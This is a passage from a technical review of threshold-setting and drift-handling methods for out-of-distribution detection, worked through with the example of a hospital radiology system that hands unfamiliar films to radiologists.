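Another approach discards the old threshold and looks for a natural gap in the recent scores. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that a fixed threshold presumes stable score distributions, and it re-estimates the threshold over a sliding window. The usual tool is Otsu's method, which engineers originally developed to separate the dark and light parts of an image. It tries every possible threshold τ and keeps the one that minimises

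**(share below τ × variance below τ) + (share above τ × variance above τ)**

For six films with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, the best split falls between 0.3 and 0.8, so the system hands off the two films above it. This requires no labelled films or specified false-alarm rate. If a software update added 0.2 to every score, the split would also rise by 0.2.

Now suppose all six films are ordinary and score 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The best split is between 0.2 and 0.3, so the system hands off three of them. Otsu's method always splits the scores into two groups, even if only one exists. When the scores follow a single bell curve, it puts the threshold in the middle. With the bell curves used for the scanner examples and 1% unfamiliar films, the hospital would hand off almost half of its films.

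Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*. Splitting the 512 most recent scores beat, on average, every fixed threshold they tried between 0.1 and 0.9. But when the stream contained only familiar ImageNet photographs, the system's accuracy with a detector trained on these splits was 37.5%, counting each rejected photograph as an error. They then inserted one image of random noise after every eight inputs, so that there would always be an unfamiliar group to find. This raised accuracy to 64.0%. On streams that did contain unfamiliar photographs, the inserted noise lowered detection from 91.7% to 88.7%. A tumour film looks much more like an ordinary film than random noise does, so such a split could easily group it with the ordinary films.

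Bad splits do more damage when the score itself depends on them. DART, a method from Lee, Yang and colleagues, splits each batch into presumed familiar and unfamiliar images, averages the features of each group, and scores later images by their relative distance to the two averages. In their main tests, half of every batch was unfamiliar. In a separate test on ImageNet, AUROC was 96.5% when half the images were familiar, 93.9% when 80% were, and only 70.3% when 90% were.

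Starting with five balanced batches and updating the averages more slowly brought AUROC back to 96.2% when 90% of the images were familiar, and to 89.2% when 99% were. At the usual batch size, five balanced batches contain 500 unfamiliar images. The hospital network receives that many unfamiliar films in five days, and someone would have to pick them out.

The two averages can also swap places. When Lee, Yang and colleagues corrupted the familiar images severely and the unfamiliar ones less, AUROC fell below 0.4%, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. DART checks for such reversals using softmax confidence, which was probably misleading here too. Lee, Yang and colleagues consider this situation unlikely in practice because both kinds of image normally come through the same camera.

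### Detectors that learn from their own decisions

Some methods go further and update the classifier on the stream. The methods Cao and colleagues tested include Tent, which adjusts a network to make its predictions on incoming images more confident. CIFAR-10 photographs were the familiar images and house numbers the unfamiliar ones. Tent raised accuracy on the photographs from 83.6% to 87.2%, but it reduced the share of house numbers the system caught from 98.4% to 52.9%. When Tent learned only from familiar images, the system caught 97.0%, so most of the drop came from house numbers that passed the filter and became training examples. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy for Open-Set Test-time Adaptation* (2026) finds a similar conflict between accuracy on familiar inputs and rejection of unfamiliar ones across several recent methods.

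*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, July 2026) is the most detailed study of this kind of failure. It tested detectors that leave the network unchanged but keep a growing memory of examples, in 96 settings with image, text and document encoders. Unfamiliar inputs made up between 1% and 50% of each stream and arrived either at random or in bursts. The basic score was nearest-neighbour distance, and the target false-alarm rate was 10%.

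Leaving everything fixed did not work well either, as thresholds calibrated on training data had an average false-alarm rate of 19.4%, 1.94 times the target. For the hospital network, that would mean about 1,920 false alarms a day instead of 990. Balachandran attributes the excess to drift between the training and test data, because the features of the test inputs were more spread out. Shifting the calibration data to the new average removed none of the excess, while an ideal correction of both average and spread removed about 75% of it.

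These are standard test sets, not years of hospital data, and some of the excess may come from calibrating on training data. A threshold calibrated on held-out test data had a false-alarm rate of 10.0%. The result therefore supports holding back films for calibration at least as much as it supports recalibrating after deployment.

The adaptive detectors had a worse problem. One kind stores unfamiliar examples and gives a high score to anything that resembles them. After each batch, it adds a fixed share of the inputs, choosing the ones that look most unfamiliar. On a day with no unfamiliar films, it therefore adds ordinary films that happen to score high. Similar ordinary films then score higher and are more likely to be added next.

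When unfamiliar inputs arrived in bursts and made up at most 10% of the stream, more than 90% of the examples the detector stored as unfamiliar were eventually familiar ones. Updating lowered the detector's AUROC by 0.163 on average, and by 0.114 when Balachandran repeated the experiment with new random seeds. When only 1% of inputs were unfamiliar and they arrived in bursts, updating made the detector worse in all 96 settings. The detectors also ended up flagging almost nothing, which in a hospital would look the same as a week with few unfamiliar cases. A second kind of detector, which stores familiar examples instead, lost only 0.026 in AUROC.

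### How the memory fills up

Balachandran found that a straight line describes the process very well:

**share of new additions that are wrong = a + b × share of the memory that is already wrong**

Here a is the error rate with a clean memory, and b measures how strongly old mistakes cause new ones. The memory stops getting worse when the two shares are equal, at a/(1 − b), provided b is below 1 and the result doesn't exceed 100%. If a is 5%, the share of the memory that is eventually wrong will be 5% when b is 0 and 50% when b is 0.9.

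The table uses the measured values of a and b for different streams.

| Unfamiliar share of the stream | a | b | Share of the memory that ends up wrong, a/(1 − b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

The feedback loop is strongest in the last row, where it makes a small initial error ten times as large, and hardly matters in the first. For a hospital with 1% unfamiliar films, the fixed quota is a bigger problem than the loop, because a detector that must add ten of every hundred films will add at least nine wrongly, even if its memory is perfect.

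The proportions also help explain why similar detectors have done well elsewhere. In Lee, Yang and colleagues' tests on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, one such detector, OODD, had an AUROC of 83.6%, compared with 65.4% for nearest neighbours. Half of those images were unfamiliar, so the detector had plenty of correct examples to add.

### A gate on the memory

Balachandran removes the loop by judging every candidate for the memory against a frozen set of familiar examples, using a frozen score, so the memory has no influence on what enters it. There is also no quota, so the detector need not add anything when no candidate qualifies.

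The gate uses e-values, which measure evidence against an input being familiar. For a familiar input, an e-value averages at most 1, so it reaches 10 at most a tenth of the time. In the paper, the e-value is 0.1 × p^(−0.9), where p is the conformal p-value. Every addition requires an e-value of at least 10, so p must be below about 0.6%. With 1,500 frozen examples, at most seven may score as high as the candidate.

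For k of the 64 inputs in a batch to enter the memory, each needs an e-value of at least 640/k, so the rule is stricter when fewer inputs qualify. With 1,500 examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,501, which gives an e-value of 72, so at least nine inputs must qualify together. A lone tumour film would never enter the memory, although the system could still hand it off.

In the main experiments, wrong examples never exceeded 11.1% of the gated memory. The guarantee holds even if an attacker chooses the unfamiliar inputs, as long as the familiar ones remain exchangeable with the frozen set. But an attacker can still evade detection by making unfamiliar inputs more like familiar ones. When Balachandran moved unfamiliar inputs 90% of the way towards their nearest familiar neighbours, the detection rate fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.

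The gated memory also brought no benefit, with a median contribution to the detection rate of zero. Because the detector reserved half of its false-alarm allowance for the memory, its detection rate for unfamiliar inputs was about 11 percentage points lower than the basic score achieved with the full allowance. Balachandran acknowledges this and presents the gate as a safety measure. A hospital with similar features would do better to leave the memory out.

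### Allowing for unfamiliar films in the stream

The same paper's corrected calibration changes only the threshold. Suppose the hospital wants a false-alarm rate of at most 10% and knows that 5% of recent films are unfamiliar. It can set the threshold to hand off 9.5% of recent films. Even if all of those were familiar, they would be 9.5/95, or 10%, of the familiar films. In general, if π is the unfamiliar share and α the target, a system that hands off at most α(1 − π) of all films meets the target, whatever the unfamiliar films look like.

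The hospital doesn't know π, so the method estimates an upper limit in the following way:

1. Compute an ordinary conformal p-value for each recent film, using the old calibration set. Without drift, half of the familiar films should have p-values above 0.5, while few unfamiliar films should.
2. Divide the share of films above 0.5 by 0.5 and subtract the result from one. If 4,700 of 10,000 films are above 0.5, the estimate is 1 − 0.47/0.5, or 6%.
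3. Add a margin for chance. With 10,000 films and 95% confidence it is 2.7 points, so the upper limit is 8.7%.
4. Multiply the target by the remaining share, which gives 10% × 91.3%, or 9.1%, and subtract another 1.4 points for chance. The new threshold hands off the top 7.8% of recent films.

If drift raises the scores of familiar films, more of them get low p-values, and the method counts them as unfamiliar. The estimate of π is then too high and the threshold stricter than necessary, which keeps false alarms below the target. If drift lowers the scores, the estimate can be too low, but this has little effect on false alarms when unfamiliar films are rare. With π at 1%, even an estimate of zero would allow a false-alarm rate of only 10%/0.99, or 10.1%. Instead of estimating π, a hospital could set it to the largest share of unfamiliar films it wants to plan for.

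Balachandran tested the method on 1,695 streams in which the old threshold's false-alarm rate was at least 12% and no more than 10% of inputs were unfamiliar. The corrected threshold's false-alarm rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%. Its median detection rate was 67% of that of an ideal threshold, which is set with labelled familiar inputs from the current stream. In the repeat with new seeds, the figure was 63%. If the ideal threshold caught 80 of the hospital's 100 daily unfamiliar films, the corrected one would catch about 54. Part of this loss occurs because the method is conservative, producing less than half of the false alarms it was allowed.

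### Two explanations for the same scores

Some of the loss is unavoidable without further assumptions. Balachandran proves this by constructing two situations that produce exactly the same stream of scores.

Suppose a threshold hands off 10% of familiar films. In an influx, familiar films haven't changed, but 5% of the stream is now unfamiliar, and the scores of these unfamiliar films are distributed exactly like those of the familiar films above the threshold. In a drift, there are no unfamiliar films, but the scores of familiar films now have the same distribution as the whole mixture in the influx. A program that has only the old calibration scores and the new stream can't distinguish the two cases, however many films it processes.

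Now suppose the hospital insists that the false-alarm rate stay at or below 10% if the cause is drift. The table shows what happens with 10,000 films.

| | Drift | Influx |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar films | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Unfamiliar films | 0 | 500 |
| Films above the old threshold | 1,450 | 1,450 |
| Unfamiliar films above the old threshold | 0 | 500 |
| Films above the new threshold | 1,000 | 1,000 |
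| Unfamiliar films above the new threshold | 0 | 345 |
| False-alarm rate, old threshold | 14.5% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate, new threshold | 10% | 6.9% |

In the influx, the old threshold hands off all 500 unfamiliar films and 10% of the 9,500 familiar ones, 1,450 in total. In the drift, the same number are handed off but all are familiar, so the false-alarm rate is 14.5%. To reduce it to 10%, the hospital must raise the threshold until only 1,000 films, or 69% of the 1,450, remain above it. The scores in the influx are identical, so the hospital must raise the threshold by the same amount there. Familiar and unfamiliar films have the same distribution of scores above the old threshold, so the new one hands off only 69% of the unfamiliar films.

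With a target α and an unfamiliar share π, the part of the stream above the old threshold is π + α(1 − π), and the hospital can keep only α of it. The highest detection rate it can guarantee is therefore

**detection ceiling = α / (π + α(1 − π))**

For α = 0.10 and π = 0.05, the ceiling is 0.10/0.145, or 69%. With the same α, it is 92% if 1% of films are unfamiliar and 53% if 10% are. With the hospital's original 5% target, it is 84% if 1% of films are unfamiliar and 64% during the outbreak, when 3% are.

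The ceiling limits the detection a method can guarantee in the worst case. Detection can be higher on real data, where unfamiliar films may be much easier to separate. Balachandran's correction kept 67% of attainable detection, but being close to 69% doesn't show that the correction is nearly optimal, because the test data were far from the worst case and the 67% is a median over several values of π.

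If the hospital kept the old threshold, it would catch all 500 unfamiliar films in the influx, but in the drift situation it would send radiologists 450 more films than it intended. Matching the new scores to the old ones, as in the mammography studies, assumes that the scores have drifted, and would miss 155 unfamiliar films if the cause were an influx instead. Keeping the old threshold looks like the better choice if a missed tumour is much worse than an unnecessary review and the radiologists can cope with the extra films.

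### Assumptions that separate drift from an influx

The two situations are indistinguishable only if the hospital has no other information. It could assume that unfamiliar films score higher than nearly all familiar ones. If all 500 unfamiliar films ranked at the top, the same 1,000 handoffs would include them all. The assumption is plausible for knee X-rays and failed exposures, but less so for a small tumour.

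Knowing the share of unfamiliar films would also distinguish the two situations, since it is zero in one and 5% in the other. Knowing only an upper limit on that share would raise, but not remove, the cap on the detection rate the hospital could guarantee. If it were sure that no more than 1% of films were unfamiliar, it could guarantee up to 92% detection at a 10% target.

Weighted p-values rely on a different assumption, that recorded features such as age explain the drift. If the extra high scores all come from the new geriatric clinic, and its patients score like the older patients in the calibration set, drift becomes much more likely than an influx of unfamiliar films. The images may also help, because the proof requires only that the scores match, and a tumour and an odd-looking pneumonia can have the same score without looking the same. A second score might separate them, but the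 same argument applies to any set of measurements if unfamiliar films match familiar ones on all of them.

A few labels may be enough to distinguish an influx from drift. In the influx, 34% of the films above the old threshold are unfamiliar, while in the drift situation none are. If a radiologist reads ten randomly chosen films from above that threshold and recognises unfamiliar films reliably, the chance of finding none in an influx is about 1.5%. The system has already handed these films to radiologists, so this check would add little work beyond recording their verdicts.

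### Certifying a threshold or refusing to

Balachandran's correction always produces a threshold, although in extreme cases that threshold hands off nothing. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, August 2026) describes a procedure that can return no threshold. It also offers a different guarantee, for which the operator specifies a maximum error rate among accepted inputs and a minimum share of inputs that the model must handle itself. A hospital might require that the model read at least 80% of films and get no more than 3% of those wrong. Without the minimum share, a system could meet the error limit by sending nearly everything to radiologists.

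The procedure uses labelled films from before the shift and unlabelled films from after it. For each threshold on a list fixed in advance, it estimates the new error rate by weighting the labelled films and measures the share of new films the system would accept. It then applies safety margins to both figures. If any thresholds still pass both tests, the procedure certifies the one with the highest guaranteed share of accepted films. Otherwise it issues no guarantee and reports which test failed.

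The amount of data needed depends on how demanding the operator is. Suppose the model could read at most 85% of films within the error limit, and the hospital requires 80%. The slack is then 5 percentage points. Liu, Qiao and colleagues show that, up to constant factors and when the slack is small, the smallest slack that the procedure can certify is

**slack ≈ (1/κ) × √(β/n) + √(β/m)**

where β is the required share, n the number of labelled old films, m the number of unlabelled new ones, and κ a measure of how far the error rate of the last films accepted exceeds the limit. Halving the slack therefore takes about four times as many films of both kinds. Unlabelled films can show how much work the model would take on, but in this method only labelled ones can show how often it would be wrong.

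The formula holds when the weights are known exactly. If the developer knows only that no weight exceeds some limit, no valid procedure can reliably certify every case where the operator's demands are achievable, even with unlimited data. Learning the weights requires further assumptions. Liu, Qiao and colleagues divide inputs into groups beforehand, such as age bands in the geriatric example, and assume that the shift changes only how common each group is. Estimating these weights adds another term to the slack.

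With exact weights, the procedure issued certificates in 583 of 1,024 simulated configurations, but with estimated weights it did so in only 8. None of the certificates was wrong. Three simpler methods without a joint guarantee broke the operator's requirements by a statistically significant amount: a weighted conformal method in 40 configurations, another method in 108, and one that used estimated weights without a safety margin in 662. With estimated weights the procedure is very safe, but it certifies fewer than 1% of configurations, so a hospital might wait a long time for its first certificate.

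The procedure also returned no threshold in a test with real data, where the system had labelled questions from one reading-comprehension dataset, SQuAD, but had to answer questions about news articles from another, NewsQA. A later analysis estimated that the system could not have answered the required share of questions within the error limit, so returning no threshold was probably right.

A certificate would not cover the tumour films. The theory assumes that every kind of new input also occurs among the labelled old ones, and that the model's error rate on each kind stays the same. New diseases violate the first assumption, and revised diagnostic criteria violate the second. The procedure could therefore certify a threshold for the geriatric clinic while films of an unknown disease were arriving. When the procedure does not certify a threshold, the hospital could hand every film to radiologists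 until it has enough labels to try again, but it is unlikely to keep that up for long at 10,000 films a day.

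## Resetting the threshold from the reviewers' verdicts

A radiologist already looks at every film the system hands off, and recording whether it was unfamiliar takes little extra work. The hospital can use these verdicts to tell drift from an influx of unfamiliar films. Balachandran proved that this can't be done from unlabelled scores alone. If radiologists confirm that many of the extra handoffs are unfamiliar, the hospital can keep its threshold. If hardly any are, the false-alarm rate has risen and the hospital has good reason to raise the threshold.

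Verdicts on handoffs are nearly enough to measure the false-alarm rate. At validation, the radiologists find 495 familiar films among the day's 575 handoffs. If the hospital counts all 9,425 accepted films as familiar, it gets a rate of 495/9,920, or 4.99%, against a true rate of 5%. But the verdicts don't show that 20 of the accepted films are unfamiliar. To find those misses, someone has to read films that the system would otherwise have handled itself.

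### Estimating misses from an audit

The method of Vishwakarma and colleagues includes such an audit. The "false positives" in their title are misses. The operator sets a maximum miss rate, such as 5%, and the method looks for the threshold that accepts the most familiar inputs within that limit:

1. Hand every film to a radiologist at first, because there is no evidence yet that any threshold is safe.
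2. Once there is a threshold, have radiologists label every film above it and a random share p of the films below it.
3. Keep the score of every film they confirm as unfamiliar. Give it a weight of 1 if the system handed it off and 1/p if the audit found it.
4. For each possible threshold, estimate the miss rate as the weight of the unfamiliar films below it divided by their total weight.
5. Add a margin for chance and choose the highest threshold at which the estimate plus the margin is at most 5%.
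6. Repeat this after every new verdict.

Suppose the hospital audits 20% of accepted films. On an average day, radiologists find 80 unfamiliar films among the handoffs and 4 of the 20 misses. Each of those 4 stands for five films, so the estimated miss rate is 20/(80 + 20), or 20%, which is correct. Without the weights it would be 4/84, or 4.8%, and the hospital would wrongly conclude that it had met its limit. (The 2024 formula divides by the number of unfamiliar inputs, which the hospital wouldn't know exactly. Dividing by the total weight comes from a 2025 extension.)

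The margin has to be wider than an ordinary confidence interval, which is valid for a single check at a time chosen in advance. A system that checks after every film has many chances to be misled by a lucky run. In the experiments the margin is

**margin = 0.5 × √((c/N) × [log log(0.75cN) + log(1/δ)])**

where N is the number of confirmed unfamiliar inputs and δ is 0.2. The factor c is 1 when radiologists read everything, and it grows when more of the evidence comes from a small audit.

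With a 5% limit on the miss rate, the system needed about 354 confirmed unfamiliar inputs before it could accept anything. When 2.5% of inputs were unfamiliar, it took about 14,200 inputs to reach that number, and about 93,000 for the miss rate to come within one percentage point of the limit. If 1% of the hospital's films were unfamiliar, its radiologists would have to read about 35,400 before the system could accept any. That many films arrive in three and a half days, but the radiologists would need two months to read them at their usual 575 a day.

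The formal guarantee uses a wider margin than the experiments do, because the experiments' margin takes its constants from simulated coin tosses. With 1,000 possible thresholds and the same δ, the proven margin falls to 5 points only after about 16,600 confirmed unfamiliar inputs. The hospital would have to read every film for more than five months to collect that many.

A strict limit on misses also raises the daily workload. With the bell curves from the scanner examples, reducing the miss rate from 20% to 5% raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%. The system would then hand off 2,075 films a day, and a 20% audit of the rest would add 1,585, so radiologists would read more than a third of all films.

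### Experiments with drift

Vishwakarma and colleagues tested the method on simulated scores and on CIFAR-10 photographs with six OOD scores, including energy, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance. When nothing drifted, the method kept the miss rate at or below 5%, while the usual 95% rule far exceeded that limit. A version of the method without a margin for chance also exceeded it.

In one simulation, the familiar inputs drifted halfway through, and their scores moved closer to those of the unfamiliar inputs. The miss rate depends only on the unfamiliar scores, so it stayed within its limit, but the system handed off more familiar inputs. Based on the simulation's parameters, the false-alarm rate at a 5% miss rate should rise from about 16% to 20%. Extra false alarms are safer than extra misses, provided that the reviewers can handle the added work.

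Drift in the unfamiliar inputs is more dangerous. In another simulation, their scores moved closer to those of the familiar inputs, which would raise the miss rate from 5% to about 8% at the threshold that was ideal before the change. The method violated its limit for a while because most of its evidence came from before the change. Using only the most recent unfamiliar inputs, such as the last 5,000, shortened the violation but left a wider margin afterwards. If the hospital received 100 unfamiliar films a day, a window of 5,000 would cover at least 50 days.

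The system can also restart when the estimated miss rate minus the margin exceeds the limit. It then discards the old evidence and hands every film to the radiologists until it has enough new verdicts. This stops the misses immediately, but the radiologists would have to read those 35,400 films again.

The guarantee holds only if the distributions stay the same. A new scanner would probably change both groups of scores at once, so the reassuring result for familiar drift doesn't show what would happen in a hospital.

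### Learning a new score from the verdicts

A new threshold can't fix a score that ranks inputs badly. *Edit Discovery in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) illustrates this with a system that decides which AI answers a person should review. As the subject of the questions changed, the system's adjustable threshold kept one type of error stable whichever score it used, but random scores still did worse than informative ones.

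In *Adaptive Scoring and Thresholding with Human Feedback for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025) therefore also use the verdicts to improve the score. They train a small network on the classifier's features to separate confirmed unfamiliar inputs from a fixed set of familiar ones. They retrain it after every 100 newly confirmed unfamiliar inputs at first, then less often. They keep the new score unless it accepts clearly fewer familiar inputs than the old one, and they set its threshold with the 2024 method.

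On CIFAR-10, with a fixed set of unfamiliar images, this method kept misses below 5%. Starting from the energy score, it eventually raised the share of familiar images accepted by over 40% compared with changing only the threshold. An ordinary classifier trained on the same verdicts exceeded the miss limit, so setting the threshold separately was important.

The learned score needs a wider margin than a fixed score because it changes over time. By the formula, the system needs roughly 70% more confirmed unfamiliar inputs before it can accept anything. The learned score can also become too specialised. When the unfamiliar images changed from scenes to CIFAR-100, the miss rate at first exceeded the limit by more than it did with a fixed score. It recovered quickly, however, and the system accepted more familiar images both before and after the change.

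The method always trains on the same familiar images, so it learns nothing from verdicts on ordinary films from a new scanner. Yamada and colleagues leave such changes in appearance to future work.

### What an audit costs

Both sets of experiments audited 20% of accepted inputs, and in most of the experiments 20% of the stream was unfamiliar. A hospital with 1% unfamiliar films might prefer to audit 1% of the 9,425 films it accepts each day, or about 94. The 9,425 films include 20 misses, so the hospital would find about one miss every five days.

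This makes the audit slow to detect changes. Suppose scanner drift doubles the misses to 40 a day without changing the workload much, as in an earlier example. The hospital could count the misses it finds over a period in which it would normally expect to find six, and raise an alarm if it finds at least 11. This rule would give a false alarm about 4% of the time and catch the doubling about 65% of the time.

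| Accepted films audited | Films read per day | Misses normally found | Length of one check | Extra misses during the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94 | One every five days | 30 days | 600 |
| 5% | 471 | One a day | 6 days | 120 |
| 20% | 1,885 | Four a day | 1.5 days | 30 |

Each check takes about 2,830 readings at any audit rate, and a higher rate only collects them faster. A hospital that knows when a new scanner will arrive could therefore audit heavily in the first days after it arrives and much less afterwards.

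The handoffs give an earlier but ambiguous warning. In the same example, the number of unfamiliar films that radiologists confirm each day falls from 80 to 60. The hospital would probably notice this within days, but it couldn't tell whether fewer unfamiliar films were arriving or the detector was missing more of them.

A smaller audit also widens the margin. At a 5% miss rate, the margin after 30 days would be about 2 points with a 20% audit and 4.6 points with a 1% audit. With the 1% audit, the system could keep its threshold only if the audit had found almost no misses.

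Choosing which films to audit might make better use of the radiologists' time. Ye and colleagues' method uses Otsu's method to split recent scores into two groups, then asks physicians about images just on the familiar side of the split. It adjusts the scores of later images that resemble the ones the physicians have judged. In tests on four collections of skin and tissue images, which used benchmark labels in place of physicians' verdicts for at most 5% of the stream, the method reduced the average miss rate at 5% false alarms from 72.6% to 60.3%.

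Most of the improvement doesn't seem to come from choosing which films to audit. With randomly chosen films and the same adjustments to later scores, the miss rate was 62.5%, and on one of the tissue collections random choice did better. Random audits are also easier to interpret. If radiologists see only films near the split, they never see the confident misses far below it, and no weighting of the audited films can make up for that. A hospital could audit borderline films more often, but every accepted film should have some known chance of selection.

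### Adjusting after every verdict

A simpler approach moves the threshold a little after each verdict. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, designed it for sets of possible answers that should contain the true one at a stated rate, but it can also control false alarms. The system hands off a film if its conformal p-value is at or below a level α_t, and updates the level after each familiar film:

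**α_{t+1} = α_t + γ × (α − err_t)**

Here α is the target, γ is the step size, and err_t is 1 if the film was a false alarm and 0 if the system accepted it. With a 5% target and γ = 0.005, which Gibbs and Candès use, each false alarm lowers the level by 0.475 percentage points and each accepted familiar film raises it by 0.025. Nineteen acceptances therefore cancel out one false alarm.

This method needs an outcome for every familiar film, but the hospital can count accepted films as familiar and be wrong about only 0.2% of them. Handoffs that reviewers confirm as unfamiliar don't change the threshold, so an influx of unfamiliar films doesn't raise it the way it can when the hospital recalibrates without labels.

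Gibbs and Candès prove that, over T updates, the average error rate satisfies

**|average error rate − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT)**

If the level starts at 5%, the right side is 191/T. After one day, or 9,900 familiar films, the average false-alarm rate must be within 1.9 points of the target, and after ten days within 0.2 points. These limits hold for any kind of drift.

The guarantee covers only the average, though. The system could accept every film for the first nine hours, raise about 190 extra false alarms later, and still meet the guarantee. The false alarms could also all be for older patients. Because the guarantee holds for any score, even a random one, it can't limit misses. To apply the rule to misses instead, the hospital would have to find out about every miss. Even then, with 100 unfamiliar films a day, the bound would take about three months to come within 2 points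 of the target.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices, predicting a range meant to contain the next day's volatility 90% of the time. A fixed level missed that target badly for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage stayed close to 90% for all 12 stocks. A larger step makes the level adapt faster to drift but also fluctuate more.

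### When verdicts arrive late

The rule adjusts quickly if reviewers give their verdicts immediately. Suppose a new scanner doubles the false-alarm rate at every level, so the right level is now 2.5%. The rule would make half of the necessary correction after about 70 familiar films, or ten minutes.

The same rule could be dangerous if verdicts arrive a day late. On the second day, the first day's verdicts arrive one by one, and each lowers the level by 0.025 points on average. After about 200 verdicts, the level reaches zero and the system stops handing off films. But the rest of the first day's verdicts keep lowering the level, and the hospital doesn't see the effect until the third day. The system would hand off nothing for nearly two days and accept about 200 unfamiliar films.

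*Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) warns of this kind of overshoot and combines labels that arrive together into one averaged update. This would help the hospital, but a single daily update with γ = 0.005 would take more than two months to make half the correction, so the hospital would need a much larger step, perhaps 0.5. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) offers another solution, which is to take turns among separate copies of the algorithm, with one copy for each round in the maximum delay. With a one-day delay, the hospital would need 10,000 copies, each handling one film a day.

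A guarantee can still hold when verdicts arrive late, but it may be weaker or need an extra assumption. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves that if feedback takes up to D rounds to arrive, some constants in its guarantees grow by a factor of D. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) has a result for late labels that requires the delay to be unrelated to the outcome. That seems unlikely in a hospital, where a radiologist can recognise a knee in seconds but may need a second scan or a biopsy to identify a tumour. If the hospital used only the verdicts it had so far, it would undercount tumours, which are the misses it most wants to find.

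### Labelled batches for language models

An operator can also collect a batch of labels and choose a new threshold from it, instead of updating after every verdict. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests this on language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to decide where to send a support ticket. The goal is to limit the error rate among the answers the system accepts. A learned risk score estimates how likely an answer is to be wrong, and the system declines to answer when the score is above the threshold.

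The procedure tests possible thresholds on labelled examples, from the strictest to the most permissive. A threshold passes if the upper 90% confidence bound on the error rate among accepted answers is below the target. Testing stops at the first failure, and the system uses the last threshold that passed.

Certifying a 10% error target takes 22 labeled accepted answers if all of them are right, and a 5% target takes 45. Even a few errors raise these numbers considerably. With 400 examples for certification, the 5% target could not be met in five of six runs with the two main models, and in those runs the system answered nothing.

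With thresholds certified before the shift, the error rate exceeded its 10% target in 4 of 27 tests with the smaller model and 6 of 27 with the larger one. When labels from a new kind of task arrived, Saeed and colleagues retrained the model if this clearly helped, then used 160 of the labelled examples to certify a separate threshold. The table shows the results of one run.

| New task | Smaller model: answered | Smaller model: errors | Larger model: answered | Larger model: errors |
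|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer requests, half outside the listed options | 44.5% | 4.5% | 67.0% | 3.5% |
| Banking questions | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| Financial news | 1.2% | 40% | 7.3% | 27% |

The new labels were very useful for customer requests, where the system had answered nothing with the old thresholds. The error rates on financial news were high, at 40% and 27%, but they come from very few answers, with two errors in five and six in 22. The smaller model also slightly exceeded its target on the original tasks, with 11.6% errors. Saeed and colleagues call certification on 160 examples fragile.

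A hospital could use the same approach after a scanner change by asking radiologists to read a random batch of new films. Verdicts on the handed-off films alone wouldn't be enough, because the target concerns the films the system accepts.

### When reviewers are wrong

All these methods treat the reviewers' verdicts as correct. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest statistical corrections for wrong labels, but don't test the corrections. Even a small error rate among reviewers can distort the estimates, because unfamiliar films are rare in an audit.

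If radiologists recognised every unfamiliar film but wrongly called 1% of familiar films unfamiliar, a 1% audit would find about one false miss a day and one real miss every five days. After weighting, the hospital would estimate about 114 misses a day and a miss rate of 57%, when the true figures are 20 and 20%. The method would then hand off far more films than necessary.

Reviewers' errors can also make the miss rate look too low, which is harder to notice and more dangerous. The visual-search research that Jaspers and colleagues cite suggests that radiologists would overlook a larger share of unfamiliar films in an audit, where such films are rarer, than among the handoffs. If radiologists recognised 85% of unfamiliar films among the handoffs but only half of those in the audit, a true miss rate of 20% would be estimated at 13%. A system with a 15% limit might then keep a threshold that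 lets through too many unfamiliar films.

These error rates are assumptions, and none of the experiments above measured real reviewers' accuracy or fatigue. Fatigue could increase reviewers' errors because the methods require more reviews just when the inputs have changed, and a restart requires a review of everything.

A second radiologist could check every film that the first one calls unfamiliar. With a 1% audit, this adds fewer than 100 readings a day and should remove most false misses. The hospital could estimate how often radiologists overlook unfamiliar films by mixing some known examples into the audit and counting how many they catch.

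## Keeping the threshold and watching the stream for drift

A hospital can also keep the threshold set during validation, monitor the distribution of scores across incoming films, and revalidate the system when that distribution changes. The threshold stays as easy to audit as before. A false alarm takes up staff time but changes no handoff decisions, whereas a mistaken automatic reset can change many. The drawback is that the old threshold stays in use, with whatever error rates it now has, until someone notices the drift and finishes revalidating the system.

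### Small shifts in large groups

Suppose a software update raises the score of every familiar film by a tenth of a standard deviation. Nobody could see this in a single film, because ordinary films differ from one another by far more than that. Even the false-alarm rate would rise only from 5% to 6.1%. But the average score of n independent films varies much less than individual scores do:

**standard deviation of the average = standard deviation of one film / √n**

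With 100 films a day, the daily average has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the shift is as large as the usual variation between days. With 10,000 films a day, the shift is ten times as large as that variation, and an engineer could see it on the first day.

Real daily averages also vary for other reasons. For example, weekends bring more emergency patients, and some patients have several films. The hospital should therefore estimate the variation from past daily averages instead of relying on the formula. If these differences alone give the daily average a standard deviation of 0.05, the total standard deviation with 10,000 films a day is 0.051, and the update shifts the average by only about twice that. Collecting more films would hardly help, but comparing each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks might.

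The daily average score can reveal drift that doesn't show in the radiologists' workload. In the earlier scanner example, where misses doubled but handoffs barely changed, the average would fall by about ten times its usual variation. But if the scores only spread out, false alarms would double while the average stayed the same, so the hospital should also track the spread or the handoff rate.

### Control charts and CUSUM

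Factories have long used statistical process control to distinguish ordinary variation from a real change in a production process. In a basic control chart, an alarm sounds when a daily average x_t falls outside

**μ₀ ± 3σ**

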